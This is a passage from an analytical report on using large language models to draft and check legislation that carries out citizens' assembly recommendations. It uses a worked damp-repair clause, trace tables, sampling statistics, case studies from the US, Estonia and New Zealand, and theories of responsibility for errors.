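| Requests to the office | Congress of 2023–24 | Congress of 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| Remainder of the 13 months, by subtraction | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

After the early rush, the office received slightly fewer requests than in the same months of the previous Congress. Hershowitz told Politico that AI would multiply an existing problem by 100, but no such increase had appeared in these totals by early 2026. The figures don't measure how long each request takes, so AI drafts could still be slowing the office down. Burke wrote only that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

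Some text may get no legal correction. By April 2025 the office had opened a "formatting only" track, which lays out clients' own text as a bill without legal review. The track began as a response to workload in general and is a sensible way to ration lawyers' time, but the ministry's damp clause would pass through such a track unchanged and look more official afterward. Politico found no bill voted on by either chamber that was written entirely by AI, although few people who use AI for drafting talk about it.

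The US Transportation Department planned to use AI for drafting on a much larger scale. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staffers, that the department intended to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, said at a meeting that it "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule" from the tool. He said of the rules, "We want good enough," and wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

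More than 100 staff had watched a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience and generated what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency publishes a planned rule. One staffer remembered, however, that the document seemed to explain the rule but lack its actual text, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

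The missing text makes the 80–90% figure hard to interpret. The preamble, in which an agency explains its reasons and answers commenters, is often far longer than the rule itself, so a tool could write 90% of the pages without drafting any of the legal text. For the damp rule, it could produce twenty good pages on damp and children's lungs without mentioning the 14 days. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". That is a poor description, because the public can use the preamble to see whether the agency listened, and judges read it to see whether the agency had good reasons.

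The demonstration is weak evidence of what Gemini can do, because a few keywords are poor instructions for any drafter. A department lawyer who gave it the statute, the safety data and a clear decision from the minister would probably get a much better draft. It is less certain that such lawyers will have time to correct the draft, because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

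According to one staffer, the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. It is unclear whether that rule or any other from the project has been published since. Outsiders could easily miss such a rule, because a published rule doesn't normally show which paragraphs AI drafted.

### When a lawyer writes and AI checks

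If a lawyer writes the damp clause and a model checks it for mistakes, any error the model misses would have been there anyway. The drawbacks are the time people spend on false alarms and the risk that they check less carefully. This division of labour is attractive because human drafters also make serious errors.

In December 2025 Estonia's parliament passed a bill to lower the tax on remote gambling in steps. The clause for 2026 set a rate of 5.5%, but a cross-reference narrowed its scope to "skill games" as defined in another part of the act, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*. Online casinos mostly offer games of chance, so from 1 January they owed nothing.

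Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led work on the bill, said in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* that a finance ministry comment in September had introduced the error by adding the words "skill games". A correction in November removed them, but they were back in the version for the second reading, which parliament passed. A reviewer who compares each draft only with the previous one can mistake a returning error for a new decision. Comparing every draft with the original aim, a lower tax on all remote gambling, would have caught the error each time.

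Tein blamed ministry officials. Jürgen Ligi, the finance minister, replied that the bill was parliament's, that he had opposed it, and that it had skipped the usual approval rounds. Parliament's chancellery dismissed an official whose mistake had led to disciplinary proceedings, though its director told ERR that the error was not the only reason (SBC News, 2026). In February, parliament voted for a correction that took effect on 1 March (SBC News, *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole*, 2026). By then the state had missed out on about €4 million, and casinos made up €500,000 of it in voluntary donations, according to ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*.

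AI played a smaller part in the discovery than some accounts suggest. Aivar Kokk, a member of the parliamentary committee, disclosed the flaw to ERR, according to SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026). Stokel-Walker credits a citizen's AI tool with flagging it, but the tool came afterwards. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, saw the news and wondered whether AI would have caught the mistake. According to modparl's *From Slip-Up to Solution*, he gave Claude and Gemini the existing law and the amendment and asked whether there were inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately. Ilves then spent three or four hours building Apsakaleidja, a website that runs every draft bill in parliament through an AI check.

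This is encouraging, because ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office had all missed the error. But Ilves already knew that the amendment contained a serious mistake, and a test on one faulty bill can't show how often a model wrongly flags sound ones. Ilves admits that some of the tool's "high risk" warnings are "very pedantic". The tool's first version also read only the draft bills, without the laws they amend. The models in Ilves's test had both documents, so the tool might have missed the error that inspired it. Still, officials told Ilves that the publicity had prompted them to use the tool, and that it had helped them find and correct new mistakes in their own bills.

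The damp clause would be a harder test. Estonia's gambling clause conflicted with the rest of the tax act, so a model could find the problem by comparing legal texts. The damp clause has no such conflict, so a model that looks for inconsistencies would probably miss the problem. To find it, the checker needs a record of what the assembly agreed. The same limit applies to software that compares bills with official drafting standards, as in GENAI4LEX-B, an Italian project backed by the Chamber of Deputies.

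### When AI only explains the text

If lawyers write the clause and AI only explains it, a mistake in the explanation doesn't change the law, but it can change how people vote on the law or whether they obey it. Two drafting and research offices have tried using AI this way, with results that at first seem to contradict each other.

New Zealand's trial covered bills that amend existing acts. The prototype compared each bill with the act it would change and summarised the effect of every clause. The summaries were weak when the model received a whole bill at once, and detailed guidelines helped mainly with simpler amendments. They improved a great deal when the model worked on one clause at a time. Catalyst, which built the prototype, says in *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI* that this "removed the limitations" and made any type of legislation manageable.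 Catalyst had a product to promote, and the office left the question of required quality for later evaluation. Nobody measured whether drafters saved time. Andy Neale, a senior official at the office, has said that halving the time to write a note would count as success.

Working clause by clause can also miss how one clause limits another. Suppose that clause 4 of the damp bill gives large landlords 14 days, and clause 9 exempts buildings from before 1960. A summary of clause 4 alone would be accurate but would mislead a tenant in an exempt building. Someone therefore has to read the summaries together to check for such limits.

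The Congressional Research Service, which provides non-partisan analysis to the US Congress, reported a much worse result. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the service had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

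New Zealand wanted a first draft good enough for a lawyer to improve, while the research service judged summaries against the standards for its own work. A summary with one misleading sentence could be a useful first draft and still fall short of the service's standards. It would help to know how many of its analysts' first drafts meet those standards before editing, but Donfried gave no figure. The service then reached a similar conclusion to New Zealand's. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that, since AI might be unable to write a summary "out of the gate", staff were breaking the job into steps. One early step is finding the bills that are about to reach a vote, which Donfried thinks AI could do well.

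### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of current AI models with professional legislative drafters. In the nearest study, *Strengthening democracy*, Koshy and Mordue (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, transcripts of final debates on three Canadian bills, about net-zero emissions, forced labour in supply chains, and online news. They asked it for three conservative and three liberal policies from each debate and compared the answers with the bills. They also checked by hand that each recommendation had a basis in something a member of parliament had said. This is a useful test of whether a model can find policy ideas in a debate, but the model wrote no clauses, and no drafter did the same task.

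Much of the other evidence is about old or small models. New Zealand tried models of between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and ended up fine-tuning one of the smallest on 200 examples of legislation. The research service's trial ran for two years, so some of its models were probably out of date before it finished. The service plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in the 2027 fiscal year. Quoting "less than 3%" as the success rate of the models a ministry can use in late 2026 would therefore be a mistake, because those models are much more capable.

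Drafts from better models still need checking. In New Zealand the larger models generally wrote better drafts, but their mistakes were harder to catch, and Catalyst worried that people would trust them too much. With a model that makes a tenth as many errors, more could get past review if the remaining ones all look like "as soon as practicable" and reviewers have stopped reading closely.

A fair comparison would give the same agreed points and the same statutes to drafters working alone, to a current model, and to drafters working with that model. Experienced lawyers would then mark the drafts without knowing who or what had produced them. They would count each of the six kinds of error separately, because a wrong section number and a lost duty shouldn't count equally. The test should measure the time from the first question about the policy to a clause that a lawyer would sign, since a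 draft generated in 20 minutes may take three days to repair. Some of the agreed points should be deliberately incomplete, such as "large landlord" without a number, to test whether the drafters and the model ask for the missing detail or guess it.

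## Checking the draft against what was agreed, and keeping the record

A reviewer can catch the ministry's weakened damp clause only by reading it beside the assembly's recommendation. Checking one clause this way takes a minute, but checking a whole bill is harder because the clauses rarely follow the order of the recommendations, one clause may carry out several recommendations, and a recommendation the drafter forgot has no clause to check.

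### Seven steps from agreed points to a signed record

Reviewers need only a spreadsheet and the documents for this check:

1. Split the deliberation output into points. Two people should do this separately and settle their differences, since one may count "repair damp within 14 days, and rehouse the tenant if it takes longer" as one point and the other as two. Participants should confirm the list before drafting starts.
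2. Link each point to the clause or clauses that carry it out. If there are none, write "missing".
3. Trace each clause back to a point. If there is none, write "added".
4. Compare the force and scope of each linked pair: who has to act, whether they must or may, for whose benefit, by when and with what exceptions.
5. Explain every difference, and name the person who made the change and the person who approved it.
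6. Return the draft and the table to the participants, and ask whether each clause means what they agreed.
7. Publish the table and the supporting record over the approver's signature.

Reviewers have to look for each agreed point in the draft and also trace each clause back to an agreed point. If they only start from the points, they will find what is missing but may never look at a clause that nobody asked for.

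### A worked example

Suppose that the damp rule was one of 40 points about renting on which the invented assembly agreed, and that the ministry used an LLM to help turn them into a bill of 52 clauses. After a lawyer's corrections, five rows of the trace table look like this:

| Agreed point | Clause | Difference | Reason, author and approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Large landlords must repair reported damp within 14 days | 9. The same duty, but the 14 days start when the tenant allows access | Narrower | A landlord may not enter without consent (Hart; approved by Osei) |
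| 12. Tenants can report damp by text message | 10. Tenants can use any electronic message | Wider | Avoids tying the law to one technology (Hart; approved by Osei) |
| 23. Large landlords must publish their repair times | None | Missing | None |
| None | 31. Landlords can appeal to the housing tribunal | Added | Penalties require a fair hearing (Hart; approved by Osei) |
| None | 47. The minister may exempt any class of landlord from any duty in the act | Added | "Flexibility" (author unknown) |

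From the full table, reviewers can calculate three measures:

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: agreed points that appear in the draft | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Grounding: clauses that trace to an agreed point | 44 of 52 | 85% |
| Force and scope: points in the draft that keep both | 30 of 36 | 83% |

The last measure leaves out the four missing points. Only 30 of the original 40 points, or 75%, reached the bill intact, which is lower than any figure in the table.

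Drafters have to add definitions, penalties and a starting date, so a perfect grounding score would be suspicious. Each of the eight added clauses still needs a stated legal reason. Clause 31 has one in the right to a fair hearing, but the "flexibility" cited for clause 47 is not a legal reason.

The bill departs from the assembly's output in 18 places. It omits four points, alters six and adds eight clauses. If the approver accepts the reasons for 16 of these departures, the legislature should hear first about the other two, the lost duty to publish repair times and clause 47.

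Clause 47 could do more damage than all the other changes together. A minister could use it to exempt every landlord that owns its homes through a company, and most tenants of large landlords might then lose all the protections the assembly agreed. Yet the clause barely affects the averages. If the ministry deleted it, grounding would rise from 85% to 86%, and the other two measures would stay the same.

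Weighting the clauses by importance would help a little, but choosing the weights is a political decision. It is simpler to agree beforehand on a list of clause types that a named person must approve before the draft can proceed, whatever the averages are. The list should include powers to exempt people, to suspend duties or to amend the act by order, as well as definitions that apply throughout. It should also include starting dates, because a routine-looking clause such as "This act takes effect on a day the minister appoints" leaves the act without force if the minister never appoints one.

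### Sampling clauses and adding up losses

Reviewers can read all 52 clauses of a bill, but if a government has an LLM rewrite 3,000 clauses of local housing rules, reviewers may have to check a random sample instead.

Suppose reviewers check 60 clauses and find no errors. If 5% of all the clauses were faulty, each clause in the sample would have a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 60 were sound would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An error rate above 5% would produce a clean sample less than once in 20 tries, so statisticians put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 5%. When a sample has no errors, dividing three by the number of clauses checked gives roughly this limit. To lower the limit to 1%, reviewers would need to check 300 clauses without finding an error.

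A limit of 5% still allows for up to 150 errors in 3,000 clauses. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the clauses they read. If they miss half, the limit roughly doubles. A single clause like number 47 would have only a 2% chance of being among the 60. Reviewers should therefore read every clause of the types on the stop list and sample the rest. They also need a separate sample of agreed points, because sampling clauses can't reveal points that the draft left out.

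Even if synthesis, drafting, official review and final editing each keep 95% of the points, only about 81% remain at the end (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), or roughly 33 of 40. This assumes that a point that is hard to preserve at one step is no more likely than any other to be lost at the next.

Testing each step separately may well give a wrong estimate of how many agreed points survive the whole chain. Suppose officials test each of four steps on all 40 points, and each step fails on two. If every step fails on the same two vague points, 38 survive. If each step fails on a different pair, only 32 do. Officials can find out which is true only by following the same points through all four steps.

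### Following ideas through an assembly's transcripts

Many ideas disappear before anyone drafts a clause, so a trace table that begins with the final recommendations leaves them out. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used LLMs to follow ideas from the first conversation to the final vote. They ran a three-day assembly in which 19 MIT undergraduates discussed how to make the campus more sustainable. Everyone wore a microphone, which produced more than 40 hours of audio and 6,300 speaking turns. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed the 16 that won at least 80% support.

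The researchers had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts ten turns at a time and extract every explicit suggestion, with the exact quotation and a short paraphrase. This produced 488 suggestions. They then converted the suggestions and recommendations into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings, and examined the 100 suggestions furthest from any recommendation.

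Of those 100, 54 were concrete proposals. The researchers compared these with the recommendations by hand and found that 33 were already covered. Eight of the others repeated one another, which left 13 workable ideas that the assembly had missed, such as reusable plates and limits on portion sizes in dining halls. The 13 ideas came from 11 students and from every stage of the process, so the omissions were not limited to one person or to the first day.

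Thirteen lost suggestions is a small number, but the researchers did not examine the other 388. Distance between embeddings is also a poor test of fidelity. "A landlord must repair damp" and "a landlord may repair damp" would probably have very similar embeddings, since they share a subject and nearly all their words. The method is good at finding forgotten subjects, but reviewers would still need to read the texts to compare their force and scope.

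The transcripts also helped explain a rejection. On the second day, the students supported a recommendation that MIT sell its investments in fossil fuels. On the third day, support fell below 80%, even though the students had added a five-year deadline. One student had learned from an expert that these investments were a tiny part of MIT's funds, and concluded that selling them was a low priority. Six others also withdrew their support, and three of them said they had changed their minds. An official who saw only the final list might assume that the students had never cared about the subject.

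The researchers checked the extraction by reading several conversations in full and comparing them with o3-mini's output. They found no clear case of a missed suggestion but many false alarms, including questions and remarks such as "let's screenshot that". After revising the instructions, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the old and new results, and it estimated that false alarms had fallen by 90%. The researchers reviewed this analysis and agreed with it, but it included the caveat that missed suggestions were hard to identify without the full transcript. The evidence that o3-mini missed almost nothing therefore comes from the researchers' own reading of a small part of the material.

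### Why a model should not be the only check on its own draft

Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose Claude partly because it comes from a different model family than o3-mini, and earlier research had found that LLMs tend to favour their own output. There is also a simpler reason to use a different model. If a model writes "an authorised officer may require" because many housing laws contain that phrase, it probably won't flag the phrase when it checks the clause. Checking in the same conversation makes this worse, because the model is then continuing text that includes the draft and any justification for it.

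A fresh conversation solves only the second problem. A model from another company may help with the first, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so two models can share a habit. Suppose a draft has ten errors and a checker finds eight. A second checker that is just as good but makes unrelated mistakes would find one or two of the remaining errors. If the second checker had the same blind spots as the first, it would find none, and the ministry could wrongly conclude that no other errors remained.

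A different model isn't necessarily a good judge either. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared general-purpose LLMs' ratings of summaries with people's ratings, and the correlation never exceeded 0.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that checked the MIT suggestions, averaged about 0.2. But each human rating came from one person comparing the summary with their own opinion, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences of taste. Newer models may also do better, and deciding whether "must" has become "may" should be easier than predicting how well a stranger will think a summary represents them.

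A ministry can test its own checker by planting errors in a copy of the draft. Someone makes ten changes, such as deleting a deadline or widening a definition, and counts how many the checker finds. Several of the changes should still read as normal legal text.

Human checkers can also miss mismatches, especially if they have read the assembly's recommendation and expect to find it in the clause. To avoid this, a lawyer who has not seen the agreed points can describe in plain words what each clause requires and of whom. A second person then compares these descriptions with the agreed points. For the ministry's original damp clause, the lawyer would have written that an official can choose to order a repair, and the mismatch with "landlords must repair within 14 days" would have been obvious.

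### Returning the draft to the participants

Only participants, not lawyers or models, can check whether the list of points captured what they meant. Going back to them need not be slow or expensive. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and Irwin, 2023) describes a process in which GPT-4 turned points of consensus into policy clauses for AI assistants. Experts and members of the public refined the text before a final public vote. Each run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the results.

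A later version of the process produced a different kind of text, which had higher support. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked about 300 Americans what a chatbot should achieve when people ask it about mental health. GPT-4 condensed the answers into objectives, seven mental-health experts revised them, and about 300 people then voted on the experts' version. Support for the final sets of objectives was 96% to 98%.

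The experts then wrote detailed rules for meeting those objectives. The public did not vote on the rules. Instead, experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's score, which could range from −1 to 1, was the share who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the objectives. The rules averaged 0.35, and the lowest scored 0.13. Konya and colleagues consider the rules reasonably aligned with the objectives. They may be right even with these scores, since a rule can serve one objective well and have no effect on the others. But the 96% applies only to the objectives, not to the rules.

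People probably find it easier to agree on objectives than on policies. A minister could exploit this by asking an assembly to approve a bill's purpose clause and then reporting near-unanimous support for the whole bill. Participants should therefore see the operative clauses.

A sensible objection is that members of the public may misjudge what a legal clause will do. Konya and colleagues separated objectives from rules because a person who wants patients to survive may still choose advice that harms them. The convener can reduce the problem by asking participants only whether a clause matches what they agreed, and leaving experts to judge whether it will work.

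Each question should include the agreed point, the clause, the drafter's reason for any difference and a concrete case: "A tenant reports damp on 1 March and lets the builder in on 5 March. The landlord must finish by 19 March. Is that what you agreed?" Participants could answer yes, no or unsure, and say separately whether they support the bill. Otherwise their answers about the clause may partly reflect their views on the bill, as happened when members of the French end-of-life convention judged the government's text partly by how they had voted.

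The convener should also collect contact details and permission to follow up at the start, because some people will drop out. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 685 of the roughly 1,000 people in an OpenAI survey returned for a follow-up. Even with a good return rate like this, the convener should check whether those who didn't return were mostly on one side.

### What to keep, and where to keep it

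The trace table gives the outcome of the check. To verify it, an outsider also needs the material behind it. For clause 9, the record might contain the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source links | Point 7 comes from the assembly's third recommendation, with the vote on it and any recorded dissent |
| Trace table | Point 7 to clause 9; narrower; reason, author and approver |
| Model and version | The supplier's exact version name, the date, the settings and the documents that the model received |
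| Instructions | The full text, including "do not add powers or exceptions" |
| Successive drafts | The model's first output, with "as soon as practicable", and every later version |
| Human edits | Hart restored "must" and "14 days" on 4 May and added the words about access |
| Approvals | Osei approved the words about access on 6 May |

The record should include the model's first output, because the same instructions may not reproduce it and suppliers withdraw old models. Without that output, a reader could not tell whether the model or Hart had introduced a change.

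Fourie and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from polishing language to contributing substance. Their own paper discloses that an LLM helped collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and assisted with the final edit. It also states that the authors checked all the facts and take responsibility. This disclosure is clear and sufficient for a short policy paper, but not for a draft law, because it doesn't name the model or identify which sentences changed.

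Three existing tools can each hold part of the record.

Akoma Ntoso is an open standard for legal documents that began as a United Nations project for African parliaments. It uses XML, a format that labels each piece of text so that software can identify it. Every section and clause can have a permanent identifier, and a document can include its dates, amendments and links to other laws. The standard also distinguishes a law from the versions of it in force at different times. A drafting office could store "point 7" in the extra information attached to clause 9. But the standard was designed for legal texts, not assemblies' recommendations, so offices would have to agree on how to record that link before other people's software could use it.

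Version control is software that programmers use to track changes. Git, the best-known system, stores each saved version with a date, an author's name and a short message, and can show the differences between any two versions. It works well for successive drafts and human edits, but anyone can type a false name unless the office requires digital signatures, and editors can write messages too vague to explain a change, such as "fixes". Someone with control of the files can also rewrite the history, although a person who kept an earlier copy could detect this. Git also highlights a change from "must" to "may" in the same way as a corrected comma.

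Decidim is an open-source participation platform that began in Barcelona. Each proposal has a page where people can comment and show support, and officials can mark it as accepted or rejected and publish their reasons. They can also link proposals to a result and report progress on it. The public can easily follow this record, which covers the start of the chain. However, "accepted" is the organiser's description, and a link to a result doesn't show that any clause has the proposal's force and scope.

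An office could use Decidim for the public input, Git for the drafts and Akoma Ntoso for the legal text, with the same point numbers in all three. A small council could manage with a spreadsheet and a folder of dated files, because consistent numbering matters more than the choice of software.

### Two AI companies' published exercises

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public what rules their AI models should follow, and have published much of how they turned the answers into rules. No court enforces these rules, but turning everyday statements into usable text takes similar work when the rules are binding.

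In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,127 statements became a "constitution", or list of principles for training a model. Moderators first cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant or unworkable ideas. The team then took the statements with the highest cross-group scores until it had 95 distinct ideas. Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. Finally, the team reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles.

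The team stopped at 95 ideas to make the document comparable with Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95. This made for a cleaner experiment, but the cutoff for public statements then depended on the length of the company's document. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723 and the median was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements scored too low to be included.

The team published enough for an outsider to trace individual statements. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which a moderator expanded to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The closest principle in the final list tells the model to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This changes an absolute ban into a comparison between two answers, and changes the test from what the model does to how users see it. The training method required the comparative form, which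 justifies the first change but not the second.

Merging statements could also add meaning. Anthropic's web page about the exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives three statements that the team combined, about saying racist or sexist things, encouraging racism, and discriminating on race or sexual preference. The merged principle also covers encouraging sexism, which none of the three mentioned. Most participants would surely have approved, but in a statute the same addition would extend a duty, so a trace table should record it.

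The reasons for rejection were useful too. Huang and colleagues explain that moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. Many AI systems can now send messages and use other software, so that reason may no longer hold. Because the team recorded the reason, someone can reopen the question.

The exercise affected research more than the company's products. The team trained a small experimental model on the public principles and had no direct measure of how well it followed them. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a model it released.

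In 2025, OpenAI compared public views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who did not read the Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts and gave their reasons. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

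OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreement. In one approach, a model proposed amendments and tested them with the same ranking model that had identified the disagreements. If the ranking model misinterpreted a passage of the Spec, this process could find a problem that didn't exist and then accept a fix for it. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on the ranking model's interpretation. In the other approach, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed a preference that the automated approach had missed, about how a chatbot should treat indirect signs of suicidal intent.

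A rule is harder to trace in this exercise than in Anthropic's because nobody had proposed one. OpenAI had to infer general rules from opinions about particular answers and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched their intent.

OpenAI did report what it refused, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. Participants can disagree with these reasons, but they know them, unlike the Icelanders whose proposals had no effect on the constitution.

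### A complete log and an explanation people can use

A log of every instruction, draft and edit is valuable to a court or an auditor, but few tenants will search it to find out why their landlord has more than 14 days. Ovadya and colleagues include legibility among their tests of a democratic process, meaning that people who did not take part should be able to understand how it reached its decision. Publishing thousands of files makes a process transparent but may not meet that test.

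A short version must leave things out, however, and the omissions can mislead. In the OpenAI follow-up, for example, Hitzig and colleagues published a long and a short version of the same opinions. The long version contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. For the short version, a model and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four per prompt, choosing highly rated ones that did not conflict.

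One prompt came from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. The long list includes one request that the chatbot clearly object on moral grounds and another that it keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The four criteria in the short version include neither request, so someone who reads only that version can't tell that people disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views.

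A statistical test would not have exposed this omission. When the researchers used each version to predict how a crowd would rank new answers, the short version matched the crowd on 76% of comparisons and the long one on 75%. The short version therefore predicts average opinion well, even though it hides some of the disagreement.

The convener should publish both a log and an explanation, and link every sentence of the explanation to the entry behind it. For clause 9, a tenant might read:

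> The assembly asked that large landlords repair damp within 14 days of a report. Under clause 9, the 14 days start when you let the builder in, because a landlord may not enter without your consent. Hart wrote this change and Osei approved it. If you think the change is wrong, you can write to Osei by 1 June.

The last sentence is as important as the others. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) argues that people need a way to contest an AI system's output as well as information about it, and that somebody must have clear authority to make changes. An LLM could draft these explanations from the trace table, but a person should check them against the clauses. Each explanation should mention any serious dissent and start with the departures that matter most, because a tenant who has to read through 16 harmless changes first will probably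 stop before reaching clause 47.

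## Deciding who answers for an error

Suppose nobody had caught the error in the ministry's damp clause and parliament had passed the model's wording, under which an official "may require" a large landlord to repair reported damp "as soon as practicable". A tenant reports a wet bedroom wall in March. In May the wall is still wet, and the tenant learns that the landlord has broken no law because no official has ordered a repair.

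At least six people or bodies handled the text, and each has an excuse that could be true:

- The convener passed on the assembly's exact words.
- The facilitator, who ran the members' discussions, helped them word the recommendation but isn't a lawyer.
- The software supplier had told customers to check whatever the model wrote.
- Hart, the drafter, had a week to prepare 52 clauses.
- Osei, who approved the clause, relied on Hart's judgement.
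- Members of parliament read the explanatory note, which said that landlords had 14 days.

If every excuse is good, the tenant gets six explanations and no repair.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article in the *American Political Science Review*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson found two common solutions inadequate. The first is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, but that person often knew nothing about the mistake, and a minister who says "I take full responsibility" can end the inquiry that should follow. The second is to hold everyone responsible together, which gives no individual much reason to change.

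He preferred to judge each person separately. An official is responsible if something they did or failed to do helped cause the result, unless they were compelled or could not reasonably have known better. By this test, Hart and Osei are both responsible if each had time to compare the clause with the recommendation. Blaming Osei more doesn't reduce Hart's responsibility, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to divide between them.

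Thompson's account fits AI drafting well, because AI mostly adds contributors to a process in which responsibility was already hard to assign. After Estonia accidentally abolished its online casino tax, the member of parliament in charge blamed ministry officials and the finance minister blamed parliament. A trace table can supply the missing evidence in such a dispute, such as the fact that Hart accepted the phrase "may require" on 4 May. It can't settle whether Hart should have had more than a week. In a 2014 article, Thompson argued that individuals should also answer for how they design an organisation's procedures, which would cover whoever set Hart's deadline.

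The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns from data can follow rules that its makers never wrote and its users can't inspect. Some harm will therefore be the fault of neither makers nor users, and society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

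Although Hart could not have predicted that the model would write "may require", Hart only had to read the words, because a draft clause has no effect until somebody approves it. Matthias's argument applies better to sorting public comments, where officials may never read most of the material. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. If the tool misread 200 letters, officials might never see the mistake. But they would still have chosen the tool and decided how many letters to check, so the responsibility gap would not be complete.

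Lauren McFerran, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, told a panel in July 2026 that a court may be unable to tell how an agency reached its decision because advanced systems are "learning from their own processes" (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). Most LLMs don't learn this way while a ministry is using them, because the supplier trains a version and then releases it. But McFerran is right that nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular phrase. An official can still justify the clause by giving reasons that would be good whoever had written it, and if the official can't do that, the clause should not go forward.

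The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that the wrong person gets blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. Her 2019 article gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors more than the automation that had left them out of practice.

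Osei could easily end up in this position. Suppose Osei used to spend ten hours a week reviewing one bill, and the ministry now uses a model to produce five bills a week. If Osei still has ten hours, that leaves two hours for each bill, or a little over two minutes per clause in a bill of 52 clauses. An inquiry will find Osei's signature at once but may find no record of who decided to produce five times as many bills.

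Superiors don't always blame their staff for an error. In 2026 an aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a US representative from Florida, pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill, including a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna defended the aide and said that most staff use such tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The mistake caused embarrassment but no other harm, so it is poor evidence of who would be blamed for a more harmful one.

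### Naming an office in advance

Somebody can owe the tenant an explanation for the damp clause even if nobody deserves blame for it, because answerability in Bovens's sense can come with a job. If the mandate makes Osei's office responsible for explaining every difference between the assembly's points and the bill, the office must explain the damp clause even if an investigation finds that nobody was careless. It must also find out what happened and propose a correction. Osei accepted this duty along with the post, so enforcing it is fairer than looking for a culprit afterwards.

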